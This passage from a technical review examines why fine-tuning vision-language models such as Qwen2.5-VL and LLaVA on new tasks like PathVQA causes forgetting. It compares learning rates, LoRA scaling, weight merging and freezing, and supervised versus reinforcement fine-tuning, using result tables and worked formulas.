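The subject matter is not the reason. PathVQA appears in several of these studies, with very different outcomes. Li and colleagues trained on it and found almost no loss on general image tests. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on the version of PathVQA in the five-field benchmark and found a collapse:

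| Test | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PathVQA (target) | 35.7 | 52.1 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 74.0 | 4.0 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 48.0 | 7.0 |
| V*Bench (small details in photographs) | 62.0 | 1.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 94.7 | 59.9 |

The learning rate is a better explanation. Liao and colleagues list a rate of 2e-5 for the language model and 2e-4 for the projector in their own method's training. If they used the same rates for ordinary fine-tuning, the language model learned at 20 times the rate that Li and colleagues recommend. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, provide more cases for comparison. They trained only the last layers of the language model and the projector, without LoRA:

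| Model and new task | Weights trained | Rate | Passes | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, ImageNet | Whole language model | 1e-6 | 1 | 61.8 → 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, ImageNet | Whole language model | 1e-5 | 1 | 61.8 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, photo captions | Last 6 layers, projector | 1e-5 | 3 | 75.7 → 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, typeset formulas | Last 6 layers, projector | 1e-5 | 3 | 71.1 → 61.2 |
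| LLaVA-1.5 7B, OKVQA | Last 12 layers, projector | 1e-4 | 1 | 66.1 → 50.4 |

The general averages come from different tests, so only the direction of the changes is comparable. All four runs at 1e-5 or above lost at least seven points. The last of these is the clearest evidence that the size of the updates matters much more than their number. It trained on OKVQA, a set of image questions that need outside knowledge. OKVQA has about 9,000 training questions, so one pass at 64 examples per update takes only about 140 updates. At a high learning rate, those updates lowered the general average by 15.7 points, whereas 80,000 updates at 1e-6 lowered the Qwen model's average by 1.5.

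Yang, He and colleagues trained the deepest layers of the language model, which may have contributed to the forgetting. *Model-Dowser* (2026) reports that forgetting becomes severe as training extends to deeper parts of the model.

For LoRA, the learning rate alone says less, because many implementations also multiply the added matrices by a fixed scale s:

y = W₀x + s · BAx

Manzari and colleagues show how s changes the size of the updates. If g is the gradient for the full weight matrix and η the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent changes the combined weights by about:

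−η · s² · (BBᵀg + gAᵀA)

Doubling s therefore makes the step four times as large at the same learning rate. Manzari and colleagues recommend a scale between 4 and 16 for their kind of system because it speeds up training, but they warn that larger values make training unstable. So readers can infer little about how far a model moved from its starting point just from knowing that it was trained with LoRA.

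The number of passes also differed. Li and colleagues' LoRA model, which retained remote sensing well after training on PathVQA, made three passes through the pathology questions, while the model that forgot the eye questions made 15. Repetition can't be the whole cause, because Li and colleagues' separate PathVQA experiment showed little general loss after about 65 passes, assuming it used the same batch size as their other full-training runs. Many passes are probably harmful mainly when each update is large.

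Finally, the tests differ in how easily they detect changes in how a model answers. Liao and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 4% on AI2D, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. The ImageNet experiments could not produce this failure, because training and tests both used letters as answers.

The learning rate thus explains much of the disagreement about full training, and the form of the tests explains some of the rest. The LoRA failures are harder to explain because they differ from the successes in scale, number of training passes, data and tests, all at the same time. A direct test would be to repeat the interior design and eye experiments with a lower learning rate or scale and change nothing else.

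### Merging old and new weights

Developers can also repair a model after training by mixing its weights with those of the starting model. Curvature-Guided Mixing, the method of Yang, He and colleagues, chooses a separate mix for each weight. It uses the same approximation as above, once for the general tasks and once for the new task. Let w_old be a weight in the starting model, w_new the same weight after training, and h_old and h_new its curvatures on the general tasks and the new one. The merged weight w should make this sum as small as possible:

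½ · h_new · (w − w_new)² + ½ · α · h_old · (w − w_old)²

The number α sets how much the general tasks count. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

w = w_new + λ · (w_old − w_new), with λ = α · h_old / (h_new + α · h_old)

Suppose training moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, and α is 0.1. If the weight matters a lot for general tasks (h_old = 6) and little for the new one (h_new = 0.2), λ is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The merged weight is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.45, most of the way back to its old value. If the curvatures are 0.5 and 0.95 instead, λ is 0.05 and the merged weight is 0.59, close to its new value.

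Calculating the exact curvatures of billions of weights would take too much computation, so the team estimated them from squared gradients. Eight examples of each general task were enough for these estimates. Estimating them for the new task slowed training by about 8%.

A second version either keeps each weight's new value or restores its old one. It gives each weight the score ½ · (h_new − α · h_old) · (w_old − w_new)² and resets those with the lowest scores. These weights moved a long way and matter more for the general tasks than for the new one. Resetting 10% of the trained layers' weights usually gave the best result.

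For LLaVA-1.5 trained on OKVQA, the scores were:

| Model | Average on eight general tests | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.1 | 52.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| Mixed weights | 64.2 | 59.8 |
| Selected weights reset | 65.7 | 60.2 |

Resetting recovered almost all of the lost general performance. The ScienceQA score, which had fallen from 70.4 to 24.5, returned to 70.6. The trade-off was clearer on photo captions. Fine-tuning had lowered the general average from 66.1 to 53.6, and resetting raised it only to 61.3 while slightly reducing caption quality.

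The theory behind the formula is less secure than these results. It assumes that fine-tuning reached the best weights for the new task, which is doubtful after one short pass, and it treats the weights as independent. Information about the new task also mattered little. Dropping h_new from the score lowered the combined measure of general and target performance only from 62.8 to 61.7, whereas choosing weights by the size of their change alone gave 54.0. The benefit comes from knowing which weights the general tasks depend on. The comparison also omits the simplest kind of merging, which applies one fixed mix to all weights and had worked well for Zhu and colleagues.

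### Freezing the most active parts

AWARe applies a similar idea before training instead of after it. Liao and colleagues run a few hundred general examples through the starting model and record how strongly each output of a weight matrix responds. For output k and example i, let aᵢₖ be the strength of the response over the whole sequence. The importance of the output is its average share of the response over B examples:

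sₖ = (1/B) · Σᵢ aᵢₖ / √(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ²)

They train only the projector and the query, key and value matrices of the attention blocks. Within these, they freeze the weights behind the 30% of outputs with the highest values and train the other weights.

When the model was trained on IconQA, this kept the general average at 60.1, compared with 61.1 before training and 44.8 with LoRA. Freezing a random 30% of outputs gave only 49.9, so the choice of outputs was important. Freezing just the most active 1% already gave 58.4, so a small part of these matrices seems to account for much of the performance on the general tests.

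In the main experiment, the general examples came from the same four question sets used for testing, which might have favoured the method. But when the examples came from MMMU instead, the average was still 59.5. For Qwen2.5-VL trained on PathVQA, AWARe kept the AI2D score at 73%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4%. However, AWARe scored lower on PathVQA, with 47.7% compared with 52.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

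Both protective methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the new task itself. The merged models beat the fine-tuned model on OKVQA, and on IconQA, AWARe reached 86.9% while full fine-tuning reached 80.2%. A method that only limits how much a model changes should not normally make it learn the new task better. The updates in the ordinary runs were probably too large for the task. Neither team compared its method with ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, so some of the benefit they report may be available without merging or freezing.

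## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement fine-tuning harms a model's old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. The usual explanation has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains on answers that the model writes itself, so it strengthens only answers the model already gives with some probability.
2. The model can therefore learn the new task with a smaller change in its answer probabilities.
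3. A smaller change on the new task does less harm to other abilities.

The first step is true by design. The second holds in simple cases, and the evidence for the third is mixed.

### An example with three answers

Suppose an X-ray shows a fracture, and the model has three possible answers, two of them correct. After training by either method, it is right 90% of the time:

| Answer | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
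|---|---|---|---|
| "No fracture" (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Yes, there is a fracture" | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.05 |
| "Fracture present" | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.85 |

The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.75 after reinforcement learning and 1.40 after supervised training. The supervised data always used the wording "Fracture present", so supervised training also made the other correct answer less likely.

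Most studies of this question use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each request, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer with reward r receives an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the starting model writes ten answers in the proportions above, four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, so it favors the correct answers regardless of their wording.

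The reinforcement column shows an ideal case where the correct answers keep their original ratio of three to one. This is the smallest possible change for a success rate of 90%, according to a formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest fully correct solution, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

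Supervised training could reach the same probabilities if its reference answers used the two wordings in the right proportions. The difference in this example therefore comes from the training answers.

### Learning to solve jigsaw puzzles

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested the two methods on a task that earlier training had apparently not covered. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and asked the model for the original order. GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL solved none of the test puzzles and placed about one piece in nine correctly, the rate expected from guessing.

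The team trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on puzzles made from about 22,000 photographs. For GRPO, the reward was the share of correctly placed pieces, plus a point for a complete solution and a point for the right format. For supervised training, they used either answers alone or reasoning that GPT-4o had written after seeing the answer.

As a control, they had the finished reinforcement-trained model solve the training puzzles and kept the roughly 65% of its replies that were correct. They then used these replies to train a fresh copy of the starting model by supervised fine-tuning. The results for the larger model were:

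| | Starting model | GRPO | Supervised, bare answers | Supervised, GPT-4o's reasoning | Supervised, GRPO model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | – | 27,360 | 400 | 4,100 | 3,000 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 60.4 | 60.3 | 21.7 | 53.5 | 57.0 |
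| MMStar (mixed questions) | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| POPE (objects in pictures) | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |

All four methods taught the task about equally well, since a difference of six points on 100 test puzzles could be chance. GRPO took 68 times as many steps as training on bare answers, and each step required the model to write several replies, but it left the other scores almost unchanged. The smaller model showed the same contrast, with its RefCOCO score falling from 88.8 to 88.4 after GRPO and to 6.1 after training on bare answers.

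Much of the damage from training on bare answers was an answer bias. When asked for an object's position in a prescribed format, the model often wrote a list of numbers, as if it were solving a puzzle. Its score of zero on MMStar also suggests that its replies were unusable, because guessing would have earned some points.

The comparison between GRPO and supervised training is not entirely fair, because GRPO used a learning rate of 1e-6 and a KL penalty, while the supervised runs used 1e-5 and no penalty. Li and colleagues had found that when the same 3-billion-parameter model was trained on ImageNet with supervision, its general scores collapsed at 1e-5 but barely changed at 1e-6. Some of GRPO's advantage on the jigsaw task may come from its lower learning rate.

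### Whether the data or the algorithm protects old abilities

The control avoids this problem because all the supervised runs used the same learning rate and batch size. Replacing GPT-4o's reasoning with the GRPO model's replies reduced the loss on RefCOCO from 37.5 points to 8.6. Most of the 37.5-point loss must have come from the content or wording of the training answers, since the algorithm was the same. GRPO lost 0.6 points, and the remaining 8-point difference could come from the learning rate, the KL penalty or the algorithm.

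In a text-only experiment, the choice of training data explained almost all of the difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and tested its instruction following with IFEval. The score fell from 80.6 to 64.4 after supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning, but only to 80.0 after supervised fine-tuning on replies from a GRPO-trained model and to 80.5 after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

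A short period of reinforcement learning was enough to produce training data for the jigsaw task that helped preserve old abilities. The team stopped GRPO after 5,472 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and paired its written reasoning with the correct answers. Supervised training on these pairs taught the task and preserved old abilities about as well as training on the finished model's replies. Most of this reasoning must originally have led to a wrong answer, so the model's familiar way of writing probably mattered more than the quality of the reasoning. Training on flawed reasoning would be a serious drawback in medicine, where a physician might rely on the model's explanation.

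The team explains the protection through perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. The GRPO model's replies had lower perplexity under the starting model than GPT-4o's did. For one small training step on an example u, the change in the probability of another example v is approximately:

Δ log p(v) ≈ η · ∇log p(v) · ∇log p(u)

Here η is the learning rate, and each ∇ is the direction of weight change that most increases that example's probability. Swapping u and v gives the same result, so Zhang and colleagues infer that if learning the old abilities made the new answers more likely, training on those answers should interfere less with the old abilities.

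Low perplexity cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Retaining by Doing*, language models trained on correct answers written by the starting model still forgot a lot, even though such answers should have low perplexity. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting. Keeping the answers close to what the model would write at that point in training seems to help.

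*Retaining by Doing* also shows that the difference between the methods can be large. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers to an arithmetic puzzle raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the puzzle by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks, including safety tests, by 36.4. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made no difference, so the penalty was not the main protection against forgetting.

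But supervised training on the starting model's own answers used a high default learning rate of 1e-4. Lowering it to 1e-5 reduced forgetting but kept the model from reaching the same score on the new task. In the ImageNet results, by contrast, a low rate barely reduced target accuracy. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised training forgets far less than earlier comparisons suggest, and recommends tuning both methods for retention as well as for the new task.

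Forgetting under supervised fine-tuning also depends on the source of the training answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B generated the answers used to train a smaller Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model. Gemma forgot much more broadly, apparently because the answers were less like its own. The smaller Qwen3 model beat the reinforcement-trained models on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark outside the training domain.

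### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and dozens with reinforcement learning, using different settings, and compared each method's best results at each level of success on the new task. The language models' scores on six held-out tests, including MMLU and IFEval, hardly changed with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, but fell sharply as supervised training approached high accuracy on the new task. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, and their learning rates overlapped with those of the supervised runs. However, the study did not test supervised language models at learning rates below 1e-5.

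To find out what predicts forgetting, the team needed many more runs than language models allowed. They therefore built a small network that named clothes and sorted handwritten digits into even and odd. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so many different solutions were possible. They trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. With about 500 runs for each method, they compared how well different measurements predicted the loss:

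| Measurement | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, from starting model to tuned model | 96% |
| KL divergence on the new task, in the reverse direction | 93% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

Runs with reinforcement learning and with two different sets of supervised labels all fell on the same curve. The team also calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. Supervised training on these labels led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that supervision does not in itself cause forgetting.

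For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. The company Sakana AI has reproduced the digit experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues, but tests of the relationship in other language models have been less successful. It did not always hold in the experiments of *Retaining by Doing*, and two other papers report mixed results:

- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation on one dataset. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, more KL divergence often went with less forgetting. Each correlation used only six models, so the reversal could be chance.
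- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no relationship under GRPO, where accuracy on the old task stayed stable across a range of KL values. It did find one under evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that earn more reward.

None of these studies directly repeats the original language-model experiments, but they do show that a developer can't use KL divergence alone to determine how much a model has forgotten.

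### Rewarding answers that change the model less

Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, taught Qwen2-VL to recognize new classes of objects in a series of tasks. Equally correct answers could differ greatly in how far they departed from the model's behaviour before the current task. The model forgot less when they rewarded only the correct answers that departed less than average, and more when they rewarded only those that departed more than average. Because this was an intervention, it gives better evidence that departure causes forgetting than a correlation would.

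Their method, RaPO (Retention-aware Policy Optimization), turns this departure into part of the reward. For each answer, D is the average log ratio of its token probabilities in the current model to those in the model before the task, with negative averages set to zero. The total reward is:

R = task reward + 0.5 · exp(−20 · D)

A correct answer with a task reward of 1 gets 1.50 if D is zero and 1.18 if D is 0.05. GRPO would reward both equally. RaPO also smooths the scale of the advantages when training switches tasks.

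Each cell below gives the final score on all tasks, then the average drop on earlier tasks from their best score:

| Series of tasks | Supervised | GRPO | RaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, ten groups of object classes | 64.5 / 39.8 | 74.7 / 20.0 | 85.9 / 4.7 |
| CUB-200, ten groups of bird species | 19.1 / 71.3 | 28.7 / 45.5 | 45.2 / 19.1 |
| COCO, five groups of objects to locate | 7.1 / 13.4 | 14.6 / 6.7 | 19.3 / 1.4 |
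| DomainNet, the same classes in six image styles | 63.1 / 1.3 | 64.5 / 0.3 | 66.3 / 0.2 |

GRPO forgot less than supervised training in all four rows, but it still lost 45.5 points on earlier bird species. The model had only five training images per class, which makes these tasks hard. In the last row, the correct labels stayed the same and every method forgot little. A hospital that changes its scanner but keeps its list of diagnoses may be closer to this case.

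Distillation from the previous model can also reduce forgetting in supervised training. On the COCO series, adding it gave 13.9 / 7.3, nearly as good as GRPO.

Lou and colleagues measured how much performance fell on earlier tasks in each series, not how much the starting model's general abilities declined. They also applied the retention reward only from the second task onward. Their results therefore do not show whether RaPO would preserve a general assistant's abilities during a single adaptation to medicine.

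### Reasoning models that became worse at perception

The strongest evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting concerns abilities that the rewards do not measure. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared released reasoning models with the general assistants they were built from and found losses in perception and faithfulness. Several models built on Qwen2.5-VL had become worse at reading visual details and at handling distorted images. The models were trained in different ways, some with written reasoning as well as rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

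In the team's own experiment, reinforcement learning substantially reduced one ability without causing a general decline. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on reasoning questions with rewards and no KL penalty. Its score on LISA, a test of marking the region that a text describes, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Only one of the other eight benchmark scores fell, by less than a point. MMBench rose from 71.8 to 77.8, and VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photographs, rose from 50.8 to 62.5.

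Phan and colleagues argue that a KL penalty may not prevent such forgetting, because it is computed on the current task. If no training request involves marking a region, the penalty does not directly measure changes in the model's ability to do so. Their remedy, RECAP, mixes in general examples and adjusts the weight of each training objective according to how quickly its loss is falling and how much it fluctuates. With RECAP, the LISA score was 67.2, slightly above the starting model's.

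Replay probably accounts for most of the improvement. Mixing the data evenly without adjusting the weights already gave 65.2. With the team's settings and the typical values they report late in training, the most variable objective would get only about 6% more weight than a stable one. That difference is so small that it is hard to attribute the other two points to the weighting without repeated runs.

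### When a specialist field cannot use it

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or a measured distance, but it can't check whether a free-text radiology report is correct. Developers can score free-text reports by their word overlap with a reference, as Google did for MedGemma 1.5's pathology reports. But that reward scores one correct wording higher than another, which removes part of reinforcement learning's advantage in the three-answer example.

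The starting model must also get some answers right, or partly right. If it answers a question correctly 1% of the time and GRPO draws eight answers, all eight are wrong in 92% of cases. With a right-or-wrong reward, every advantage is zero in those cases and the model learns nothing from the question. The jigsaw models solved no puzzles before training, so the partial credit for each correctly placed piece was probably essential.

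*S-GRPO* (2026) deals with this by giving the model supervised help at first and reducing that help as the model's own answers improve. It reports matching full fine-tuning on the new task while better preserving general abilities. For medical images, *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO left notable gaps in recognition. Its method adds medical knowledge to the prompts and uses rewards designed for medical tasks, including one for conditions with several grades.

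Developers of medical models often use supervised training before reinforcement learning. *OpenMedReason* (2026) describes this order for a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL, and *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) for chest X-ray models. Any general ability lost in the supervised stage is already missing when reinforcement learning begins.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), a text-only study, used supervised fine-tuning to teach a LLaMA model to list the diseases in radiology reports. The model then stopped explaining its answers and wrote only the list. A second stage of training, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO, partly restored the explanations, so at least some of the ability to explain had probably survived the fine-tuning.

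Two radiologists also compared 50 pairs of explanations from before and after GRPO. One preferred the later version in 30 cases and the earlier one in 17, while the other preferred the later version in 18 and the earlier one in 11. Neither margin is large enough to rule out chance. The study also gives little indication of how much general ability LLaMA would have kept if its developers had used reinforcement learning from the start.
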